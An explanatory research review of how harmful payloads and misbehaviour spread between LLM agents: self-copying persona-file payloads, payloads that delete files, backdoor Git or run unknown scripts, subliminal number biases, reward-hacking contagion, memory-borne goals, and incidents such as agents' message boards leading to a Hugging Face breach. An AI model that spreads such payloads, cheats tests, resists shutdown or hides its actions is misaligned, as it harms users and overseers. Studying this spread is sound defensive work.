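The second experiment tested whether a payload could survive many hops. Two agents in separate, isolated workspaces could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the agents' contexts, leaving only their files. Each agent had a memory file and SOUL.md, OpenClaw's persona file, which the harness adds to the system prompt every time the agent starts.

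The first agent's SOUL.md contained only the payload. After the first agent met a clean agent, a model examined the clean agent's files. That agent counted as infected if its files reflected the payload and contained instructions likely to make it spread the payload when it next started. Infected agents then began a new session and met new clean agents.

Following every infection would soon have required thousands of runs, so the researchers kept the number of meetings at each hop fixed and divided them among the newly infected agents. If two out of ten targets picked up the payload, each of those two met five clean agents at the next hop.

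This estimates the chance of infection at each hop, but not how often a payload gets from one end of a chain to the other. If each agent met only one other and infected it half the time, the payload would get through ten hops in about one chain in a thousand. The rates for later hops are also less certain than they look, because all the meetings at a late hop may descend from a few early infections.

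### When the payload survives and the idea doesn't

The researchers measured the spread of the ideologies separately from their content. They let a payload continue as long as an agent's files held something likely to make the agent pass it on, even if the message had changed. They then asked infected agents questions designed to bring out the original ideology, and a model scored the answers from 0 to 2. To test for the AI welfare ideology, one question came from a user who wanted tips on shutting down outdated AI agents. An infected agent replied that it wasn't the right one to advise on this, because its files described an agreement to treat other minds as having inherent worth.

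The payloads from the coding team did poorly in the chain. The payloads for AI supremacy and German dominance didn't infect even the first clean agent, and the whale-concern payload lasted only a few hops. Those for AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance got through all ten hops, but their ideology scores were low and tended to fall.

The researchers then evolved new payloads in the chain itself and scored them on spread and ideology over two hops. Some kept their ideology mostly intact for ten hops. Others continued to infect agents at about the same rate while the ideology faded.

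Several payloads changed in content as they passed between agents. A call for AI rights became a habit of acknowledging other minds, with no mention of rights. A message about American dominance became a note about how agents depend on Linux and a common type of processor. The original AI supremacy payload was that humans should set the goals and that AI was superior at everything else. By a late hop, an agent with this payload described itself as idle and waiting for humans to give it something to do.

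The message changed for two main reasons. The clean agents already had OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, with its advice on being helpful, and they often blended the new message into it instead of overwriting it. Each agent also reworded the message, which usually made it shorter and often made it closer to something agents would readily accept.

The second cause works against harmful goals in particular. If an agent drops the most objectionable part of a message, the next agent has less reason to refuse the message. The shorter version can spread at least as well as the original, so a steady infection rate is no evidence that the goal has survived.

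Evolution produced payloads that avoided this by including instructions to copy some or all of their text word for word. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare such payloads to quines, computer programs that print their own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often followed instructions to replace its entire SOUL.md with the payload. Claude Haiku 4.5 overwrote that file less readily, so the payloads that worked on it spread through extra files that agents shared verbatim. No harmful ideology spread on Haiku in the chain.

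Exact copying preserves a harmful message, but it also makes the message easier to stop. A filter that recognises one copy will recognise the others, and every new agent sees the objectionable part in full.

The evolved payloads also shared an odd style, full of references to resonance, protocols, science-fiction networks and the survival of memory. Selection didn't create this style. When the researchers simply asked Kimi K2.5 for payloads, 96% featured consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of the successful evolved ones. Rewriting payloads without the style generally weakened the harmful ones more than the harmless ones, though a rewritten American dominance payload did better than the original. The style may make a harmful idea more acceptable to a model, or the model may associate it with spreading things. In a separate test on two open-weight models, adding a pattern of internal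 activity associated with the style made the models contact other agents more often.

### Payloads that ask for an action

An action is easier to check than an ideology. Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved four payloads that asked agents to do one of the following:

- create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency
- secretly change the version-control program Git so that it labelled every file the user saved with it
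- delete files from the user's home directory
- run an installation script from an unknown source

Four payloads, developed mainly against Claude Haiku 4.5, spread on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth, meant to steal secrets, failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

The infection rate dropped a little at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant, because most agents copied the payload exactly. Agents that passed it on didn't always obey it. Some agents inspected the installation script before running it, so fewer of them carried out that action exactly as specified.

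Where an agent stored the payload made a large difference at the next hop:

| Where the spreading agent had the payload | Share of newly infected agents | Infected the next agent | Spreader didn't pass it on | Target didn't accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, placed there by the researchers | (first agent) | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md, written there by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
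| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap between 55% and 17% arose because agents with the payload in a file other than SOUL.md were less likely to try to pass it on. They often missed the payload at the start of the new session, or read it and ignored it. Among agents that tried, the success rates were closer, at 71% (55 of 77) for SOUL.md and 55% (17 of 31) for other files. Automatic loading therefore seems to matter mainly because it makes the next instance act on the instruction.

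The comparison isn't a clean experiment, though, because the agents chose where to store the payload. Those that kept it out of SOUL.md may have treated it more skeptically and written down a weaker version, which would also have reduced their success.

All four payloads survived a longer, 20-hop test in which the researchers deleted everything except SOUL.md between sessions. The Git and file-deletion payloads stayed close to their original text because altered versions soon died out. The installation payload lost much of its text. The advertising payload split into versions that stayed fairly close to the original and others that shared almost nothing with it.

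Some of the altered versions of the advertising and installation payloads then infected clean agents more often than the originals had. One change credited the text to a named agent, which made it look more legitimate. Others softened the commands or added reasons for continuing the chain. A payload can therefore get better at spreading without anyone redesigning it, but this process doesn't favor versions that keep the original purpose.

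### Capability alone doesn't predict resistance

The researchers also tried the action payloads on models they hadn't evolved them for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the first agent, which had the payload in its own SOUL.md, refused to spread it, deleted it and warned the agent it met. The researchers also tried to evolve harmless action payloads against Sonnet, and failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when the target's SOUL.md was empty. Both models treated self-copying instructions as a problem regardless of the action involved.

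Greater capability did not guarantee resistance. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, although it had been immune to the AI supremacy ideology in the coding team. A model may reject an openly harmful ideology and still accept a harmful chore that another agent presents as useful. A model can also avoid infection by being bad at the task, as when DeepSeek failed to record the AI welfare ideology and when GPT-3.5 sometimes garbled the payloads in Lee and Tiwari's tests.

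A model's attitude to self-copying instructions may be a better predictor. That would explain why a paragraph warning agents about such instructions was enough to block infection in the chain. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, and we can't tell from the results how the strongest models of December 2026 would behave.

Agents with an empty SOUL.md and nothing to do were the easiest to infect. Giving agents programming tasks reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents focused on their project files and failed to pass the payload on. A strong personality did not protect agents, as one that talked like a pirate still accepted the installation payload. Agents that believed they were meeting through a social network were much more suspicious of what they received.

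### How many meetings does growth need?

Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when a payload will spread exponentially. The average number of new infections that each infected agent causes is

fresh agents met × chance of infection at each meeting

Infections again grow only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. When the payload is in SOUL.md, each meeting has a 55% chance of infection, so two meetings are enough, with an average of 1.10. When it is in another file, the chance is 17%, so growth takes six meetings, which give an average of 1.02, compared with 0.85 for five.

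Even then, growth is barely possible. An agent that meets two others and has a 55% chance of infecting each will infect neither about 20% of the time. If every later agent has the same odds, an outbreak that starts with one agent will die out about two times in three. If each agent instead meets six others and has a 17% chance of infecting each, the outbreak will die out about 95% of the time. The chance of infection also depends on which file stores the instructions. If 88% of infected agents use SOUL.md and 12% use another file, the average chance is about 50%, and two meetings per agent barely sustain the spread.

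These figures don't carry over to real networks. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a similar model in which growth depends on how many agents an infected one reaches before it recovers or somebody resets it. They warn against estimating the growth number directly from a one-step test, because agents may meet the same contacts repeatedly, run out of new ones or share a cause of failure. Security controls can also interrupt the spread. Estimating growth would require measuring contacts and recovery in a working system.

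The chain favoured the payload because every target was clean, had little else to do, and received messages directly in its prompt. The payloads were also tuned to two fairly susceptible models. If half the agents in a network ran a model that always refused, as Sonnet 4.6 did, the average chance of infection would fall from 55% to 27.5%, and growth would take four meetings instead of two.

Some features of real networks would instead help the payload spread. An agent might stay infected for weeks and interact with hundreds of others, and many agents might read a single shared file.

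Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a more realistic setting, a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They first had six agents fill it with posts. A clean agent then browsed the site, where the newest post contained a payload. If the agent stored the payload, the researchers wiped its context, added new posts and let it return. To continue the chain, it had to write a post that could infect another agent.

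Extensive searches with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash found no payload that infected an agent at the second hop, even when the requested action was harmless and the agents had an empty SOUL.md. Some first posts infected agents, but those agents then wrote heavily diluted versions. One payload described a simple ritual for welcoming new agents, and the next agent turned it into a long reflection on consciousness and impermanence. The researchers also searched posts on the real Moltbook and found no payload that had clearly spread from agent to agent over several hops.

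The researchers had more success when a script, rather than the agent, copied the text. The payload persuaded an agent to run the script, which overwrote the agent's SOUL.md with a perfect copy. This spread the text one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, but only about 5% with GPT-5.4, and it didn't work on Haiku. The researchers didn't test further hops. Since the script does the copying, this is closer to conventional malware than to one agent persuading another.

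### A bias carried by a number

A payload might avoid both drift and filters if the text that spreads has no obvious connection with its effect. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested this with what they call subliminal prompting. It resembles subliminal learning, in which one model passed on its preference for owls through numbers used as training data, but here the numbers go into a prompt, without any training.

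Their method relies on accidental associations inside a model. For example, telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved the number 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. To find such links, the researchers tried every three-digit number from 000 to 999 and, for each of ten animals, chose the ten numbers that most increased the model's preference for that animal.

They then arranged six agents in a chain. The first agent's system prompt told it to love the chosen number, while the other five had an ordinary system prompt. A user asked the first agent to make sure everyone mentioned the number often and with enthusiasm. Each agent wrote an answer and an instruction for the next one. Afterwards, they asked each agent for its favourite animal 200 times, and repeated the whole conversation with 20 random seeds. They excluded conversations that mentioned the target animal,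 which made up fewer than 1% of the total.

Talking enthusiastically about any number can change a model's answers, so the experiment included the same conversations with ten random numbers for comparison. The table shows how many times more often agents named the target animal after conversations about the linked numbers than after those about random ones, averaged over the ten numbers.

| Target animal | First agent | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
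|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 217× | 6.7× | 3.8× | 1.4× | 1.9× | 2.0× |
| Lion | 20× | 6.3× | 5.0× | 3.3× | 2.0× | 2.1× |
| Kangaroo | 5.6× | 5.7× | 3.7× | 2.1× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| Penguin | 3.4× | 1.8× | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.1× | 1.0× |

The bias weakened with distance but often persisted. For the first three agents, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant in 29 of the 30 combinations of animal and agent. It remained significant for six of the ten animals at the fourth agent, five at the fifth and three at the sixth.

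The results were similar in a second arrangement, where replies also travelled back along the chain to the first agent. Both arrangements have few connections between agents, and neither tests what happens when one biased agent talks directly to many others. Weckbecker and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in that case.

The multiples make the effect sound larger than it is. With the strongest number for the lion, the first agent named the lion 1,386 times as often as normal. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the normal rate must have been below 0.08%. The sixth agent named the lion 9.4 times as often as normal, which is less than 1% of its answers.

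A preference for lions is harmless, so the researchers also tested truthfulness. They used 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and a chain of only three agents. They selected ten numbers that lowered the first agent's accuracy and ten that raised it, then compared all three agents after the conversations.

| | Accuracy with "deceitful" numbers | Accuracy with "truthful" numbers | Difference in percentage points |
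|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 70.8% | 71.8% | 1.0 |
| Second agent | 73.2% | 73.8% | 0.6 |
| Third agent | 73.8% | 74.2% | 0.4 |

The differences are statistically significant, but the one at the third agent amounts to about three questions out of 684. The conversation itself lowered the score more. The model scored 78.7% without it, and the third agent scored 4.5 points lower than that even with the "truthful" numbers. An openly malicious system prompt reduced the score to 63.4%.

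These results show that a hidden influence can pass through an agent that never saw the original system prompt, but not that agents acquire a goal of deceiving anyone. The conference version of *Thought Virus* changed the subtitle from "Viral Misalignment" to "Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems", which describes the findings better.

The method also depends on all the agents running similar models. One model may associate a number with lions when another doesn't, so a network of different models could pass the number along but lose the bias. Weckbecker and colleagues studied only small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights.

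### Can a harmful goal travel far?

A slogan survives if agents repeat it, and a bias survives if it keeps shifting their answers slightly. A goal survives only if agents recognise when it applies to a new situation and choose actions that serve it. Neither set of experiments tested this fully. *Mind Viruses* put infected agents in new situations by asking them questions about ideology, but mostly measured what they wrote in reply. The action payloads led agents to take real actions, but the text specified those actions in advance.

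The best evidence that a harmful goal can pass from agent to agent comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which accepted harmful ideologies and kept much of their content over several hops when the payload included an instruction to copy it exactly. But this was one susceptible model, tested with payloads evolved for it, in short meetings between agents that had little else to do. Spread over long distances therefore seems possible in a network of similar agents but unlikely in a typical one.

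The drift results are some evidence against the idea that agents could get a sticky goal past filters by rewording it. Agents in the chain that reworded the message tended to lose the harmful part first. But these agents had only just encountered the idea, and a model that had reasoned its way to a goal over a long task might explain it more faithfully. Nobody has yet shown that a harmful goal can survive after many agents in a row have freely reworded it.

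Agents doing real work may dilute an outside influence even faster, because they have their own information. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, asked chains of three agents whether voters should recall each of 32 Taiwanese politicians. Every agent read the same background material, but only the first also saw ten social media comments, most of which favoured recall. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first agent's judgement by 0.171. The shift fell to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, 54% less than at the first.

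The later agents seemed to return partway to what their own evidence suggested. When an agent received a judgement that differed from the one it had reached alone, it changed the received judgement 42% of the time. The remaining influence passed mainly through the written reasons. When agents forwarded only a position and a confidence score, the later agents moved by 0.021 from their own judgements, compared with 0.097 when they also received the reasons. But Hsu and colleagues found that only 4.9% of the first agent's explanations repeated a claim from the comments, so a monitor searching for borrowed claims would usually miss the influence.

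Hidden influence can be much stronger than it was in the number experiments. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) filled a single prompt with many weak cues, such as the choice between two phrasings of an irrelevant sentence. By rewording a short story, they changed Qwen3-8B's answer to an unrelated moral question from "no" with 94% probability to "yes" with 99.93%. The cues often worked on other models too.

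They didn't test whether this influence could spread between agents. It might not spread far, since an agent that retold the story would probably replace the carefully chosen phrases with its own. Exact copying would preserve them, as it does for an openly stated instruction. But a cue that changes the answer to one question is very different from a goal that an agent can pursue in situations nobody anticipated.

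So far, an exact copy preserves a harmful goal best, but it is also the easiest text to recognise. Retelling makes a message harder to recognise but tends to soften it, and the hidden biases tested so far carry too little information to describe a plan. This trade-off doesn't apply in the same way to an idea that models already find acceptable, because agents have less reason to soften or refuse it. In the coding team, concern for AI welfare spread on nearly every model, including some that rejected AI supremacy. In the chain, it led an agent to refuse to help shut down other agents. The researchers had classed this ideology as benign, but a developer might well consider that refusal misaligned.

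## Does bad behaviour spread when nobody planted it?

Unlike most engineered payloads, a bad habit in a shared codebase contains no instruction to pass it on. METR (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in after finding other agents' message board. Only an experiment can show what such agents would have done without the board.

Most experiments so far have studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. For example, a program might simply return the answer a test expects.

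### One accepted cheat

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents from six commercial models. More than 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem whose test file contained one wrong answer, so every correct program failed a test. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

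Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that worked for three rounds and shared a record of what each teammate submitted in the previous round. The software labelled programs "accepted" if they passed the tests and "rejected" if they didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

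Nobody planted the first cheats in these teams, yet 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which accurately stated that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a follow-up, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. In the original teams, the record then spread the cheating.

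Cheats might simply have piled up on the problems that were easiest to cheat on. To rule this out, Vaid ran experiments that controlled what was in the record. One of them varied the number of accepted cheats:

| Model | Cheated with no cheats in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

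Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a filter for repeated text would have had nothing to match.

### Catching the cheat doesn't undo it

Vaid next kept the cheat the same but changed its recorded outcome. When the cheat was recorded as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also included an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it.

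In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results (34%) went on to cheat. It's hard to say how much of this cheating came from seeing the cheat, because Luna's cheating rate without seeing one ranged from 0% to 44% across the experiments. But agents that see a rejected cheat still see a program that passes the tests, which no honest program can do.

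Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record carried no labels, an honest agent's chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record listed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

### New problems and larger networks

The habit partly carried over to new tasks. Within a single conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the difference disappeared.

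Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest work, and the record had no labels. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

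That gap probably overstates a neighbour's influence, since cheating neighbours were most common where cheating had already spread. The outbreaks also ended when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### A teammate's word

Hearing about a cheat seems to influence agents much less than seeing one. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave similarly impossible tasks to 1,260 agents from seven models. Each team had three agents and a scripted fourth teammate. In some teams, the scripted teammate said it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did this with broken tests. In others, it said it had left the test failing and reported it, and in the rest it said nothing.

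With a silent teammate, 62.9% of agents cheated. An admission of cheating raised this to 66.2%, and an honest example lowered it to 55.7%.

The agents were already under pressure to cheat, which may explain why the admission added so little. Their instructions said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, and that three earlier attempts had failed and drawn criticism. In the team's earlier work, two of the seven models never cheated and one always did, so no message could have changed the average much. It may also have mattered that the teammate showed no code and that each agent had a different task.

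The excuse that cheating is normal spread more clearly than cheating itself. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal after the teammate's admission, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent.

### A habit learned in training

Reward hacking can also begin in training and then spread to models without that training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models on coding tasks with a test program that could be fooled. One of them, a Qwen model, learned to add a settings file that made failed tests appear as passed. The researchers then gave other models examples of its code from different tasks. The table shows how often five of them used a hack after seeing ten examples.

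| Model | Hacked on the first attempt | Hacked on a later attempt, if the first failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

GPT-5.5 seemed almost unaffected by bad examples until it had failed and could try again. The ranking also differs from Vaid's, where the OpenAI models cheated readily and the one Claude model never did. The two studies used different model versions and different cheats, so neither supports a general claim about which company's models resist bad examples.

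Hacks also spread through plain language. When the Qwen model wrote only the plans, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a hack on 10% to 14% of problems. It never used one when the plans came from an untrained version of Qwen.

Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents in which only the first agent had learned to hack. Across all the tasks, honest solutions generally crowded out the hacks. On tasks that a model could solve no more than half the time, the hacks survived in several chains, and in one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's they became more common. Their analysis explains why difficulty matters. While hacks are still rare, their share of the passing programs grows if

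examples shown × chance of hacking after seeing one hack ÷ chance of passing without seeing any

is above one. Suppose an agent sees five examples and has a 4% chance of copying a single hack. If it passes half its tasks anyway, the result is 5 × 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the hack dies out. If it passes only a tenth of them, the result is 2.

In Gemini's chains, the comments justifying the hack became more frequent and more persuasive at later hops. A hack is less likely to weaken from hop to hop than the ideologies in *Mind Viruses*, because agents handed on only programs that passed the tests, and a program with a broken hack would usually have failed.

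### Misalignment contagion

The term "misalignment contagion" comes from *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations between models. The researchers had three copies of a model play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The players talked before each of five rounds. The researchers measured 12 traits with yes-or-no questions before and after the game. They ran more than 3,500 games on four open-weight models.

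In some games, all three players had the same neutral instructions to play competitively. In others, one player had instructions to win by any means, including lying, another had instructions to value cooperation, and the third had the neutral instructions. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the neutral player's score for Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people).

| Model | All players neutral | With a malicious and a benevolent player |
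|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 |

The difference between the columns is the best measure of contagion, because competition alone changed some scores. Averaged over four antisocial traits, the difference was about 25 points for Llama and 9 for DeepSeek, but only one or two for the other models. These scores are based on what models say about themselves, and the study didn't test whether they behaved worse in a later task.

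### Taking over another agent's work

When a long task fills a model's context, the harness can replace the earlier text with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and let several models continue from it in a simulation.

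They also edited the summary to make clear that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 attacked in every trial even after 16 such edits, and in 3 of 25 trials when the summary also included an instruction not to attack. Six of the seven models often continued the attack even though, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people.

The replays don't show how much of this came from the summary. Every model also inherited an unfinished cybersecurity task, and the researchers saw similar attacks in new scenarios built around other challenges.

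Tests of this kind can also make a model look safer than it is, if it recognises that the earlier steps aren't its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, placed models partway through misconduct and then asked who had written the earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing them 88% of the time. Some of this may be a general tendency to deny authorship, since Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work on ordinary coding tasks.

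*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a goal can pass from one agent to another through memory. The researchers gave one agent a misaligned system prompt but withheld something it needed to act, such as a tool or a permission. A second agent with an ordinary prompt then read the first agent's memory and was able to act. In one scenario, the first agent's goal was to delete a folder that it treated as a security risk. It left a note, and the second agent deleted the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

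Across 20 scenarios and ten models, the second agent took the harmful action in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal. The rate was 18% when the prompt described only the first agent's values, and zero when both agents had ordinary prompts. But an automated search had selected prompts that produced the behaviour, so the 18% figure is not an estimate of how often a model with odd values would do this.

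Das and colleagues ran eight tests of how long the notes stayed effective as unrelated sessions kept adding to the memory. In five of them, the note was still almost fully effective after 100 sessions. It lost its effect in the other three, which had the most harmful goals. In one of these, an intermediate agent added a warning that the note was malicious.

### A norm, a role or a goal?

An agent that copies misconduct may have concluded that the group permits it. It may instead be continuing a role set by its context, as it would continue a story in the same style. Or it may have adopted a goal, which it would pursue in new situations and using methods nobody had shown it.

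Vaid's labels are the best evidence that agents follow an apparent norm, because only the stated status of the code changed. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) also found that information about other agents' conduct could make agents much more or less likely to follow a regulation. The norm seems to come mainly from the system's verdict, since an endorsement from the cheater had no effect in Vaid's tests. But some agents may have needed only a way to cheat. Seeing a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 to 12 out of 60, and presenting it as a teammate's accepted work made no further difference.

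The idea that agents continue a role fits two results. The carry-over mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over. In the games, repeating the instruction to play competitively made the neutral players more antisocial, and adding statements that reflected their original traits removed most of the change. But a wish to be consistent with their own past doesn't explain why Vaid's agents copied a cheat. They copied a teammate's cheat in all 84 trials, but copied the same cheat in only 72 when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. The replays of Mythos 5's attack can't show whether it was continuing a role or was narrowly focused on finishing the task.

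Only the memory experiment provides much evidence about goals, and even there many of the second agents seem to have treated the note as an instruction. They attempted the harmful action in 72% of trials when the opportunity was present, but also in 32% when it was missing or unsuitable and an agent that understood the goal would have had reason to wait. Das and colleagues also didn't test whether the second agent would write the goal down for a third, as it would have to if the goal were sticky. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* raises the related question of whether a model goes back to normal once it has carried out another model's goal.

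None of these experiments shows an ambitious long-term goal arising and spreading by itself. A reward hack has a short-term purpose, which is met once the program passes. The researchers supplied the more ambitious goals in the memory experiment, such as self-exfiltration, and the plainly harmful goals succeeded less often than the others (48% against 68%). Testing Anderson's prediction that swarms drift towards bigger aims would take much longer experiments.

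Redwood Research expects AI companies to build safeguards against unintentional spread, because its effects would be visible to the people overseeing the models. It worries more about an instance that spreads its values on purpose and tries to get around those safeguards. The cheats in Vaid's teams were visible in the shared record. In the memory experiment, some second agents took the harmful action after an explicit goal had been passed on. Of these, 53% told the user nothing that revealed it, though they weren't necessarily hiding it.

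## What has happened outside planned experiments

When several copies of a model misbehave in the same way, one may have influenced the others through text, or they may all have reacted to the same training, task or faulty environment. These explanations are hard to tell apart afterwards because incidents rarely have a control group showing what the agents would have done alone.

Separate runs of a model can look coordinated when their behaviour has a shared cause. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company during a cybersecurity exercise that was supposed to have no internet access, but Anthropic found that they had no contact with one another. Claude recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target and Claude could reach it.

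These runs make up one of the four incidents Anthropic found by searching its transcripts. The other three incidents involved one run each, and all seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The package was ordinary software rather than instructions for a model. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents in any of the seven runs.

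The evidence for spread is better when a later agent read what an earlier one had written and then changed course. It is better still if the later agent picked up details that it probably wouldn't have thought of by itself. The known cases vary a lot by this standard:

| Case | What passed between instances | Support for spread through text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message boards | Requests, credentials, methods and assignments | Strong for methods and plans, weaker for goals |
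| Notebook shared by research agents at Anthropic | A decision to hold back on a task | Fairly strong |
| Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's tests | Messages and user accounts | Moderate |
| Microsoft's platform for agents | A message that asked readers to forward it | Strong, but researchers planted it |
| Chatbot personas | Prompts that users copied | Moderate, and people did the copying |
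| Grok's "MechaHitler" posts | Possibly public posts | Weak |
| Moltbook | Posts, some perhaps written by people | Weak |
| Attack through Cline, a coding assistant | Nothing known | None beyond the first agent |
| The four Claude incidents above | Nothing | None |

As far as the companies and researchers involved have reported, nobody copied any model weights in these cases.

### Ten weeks of notes at OpenAI

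OpenAI's agents started leaving each other notes during training, two months before agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. On 12 May 2026, an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, it left a note in a store of software packages that many agents used, asking for the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, which gradually turned the store into a message board. OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate.

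OpenAI staff came across the board more than once before the attack. One team saw an agent using it in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the board again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents used the package store so heavily that it crashed.

OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. Fortune (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut the operation down. But OpenAI later said that the deletion was a side effect of the repair, and that the leaders who handled the outage didn't realise that agents were using a message board or why it mattered.

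Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion. The company used AI agents to analyse a log of over 17,000 events and worked out which credentials the intruder had touched, but it didn't know which model was responsible. The log covered what the intruding agents did at Hugging Face, but the notes that had led them there were on OpenAI's systems.

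OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems, and disabled the repositories that the agents were using as boards. The boards had operated for about ten weeks, with a gap of roughly three days after the crash.

### Methods, plans and goals

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

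These agents had much in common before they read the board. About 95% of them ran on one experimental model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Many also had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

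Agents stuck on impossible tasks had the same reason to look for a way to cheat, and the package store was one of the few things they could reach. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Those that found it may therefore have been easier to influence than other agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but METR studied only those that used the board, so it couldn't compare them with similar agents that never saw it.

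The timing of the attack is much harder to explain without the board. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. Early the next morning, it found a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced this and posted the result. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that their participation rose from about 20% to over 90% by that afternoon. New information had appeared on the board during this time, while the agents' model and tasks stayed the same.

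Hundreds of agents could read the same post, so much of this spread went directly from one writer to many readers. METR also traced longer chains. About ten hours after the main board appeared, its founder heard from a new agent that had the same task and much more computing budget left. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent skipped an investigation that the notes described as already done. The new agent then gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that METR could trace to the new agent.

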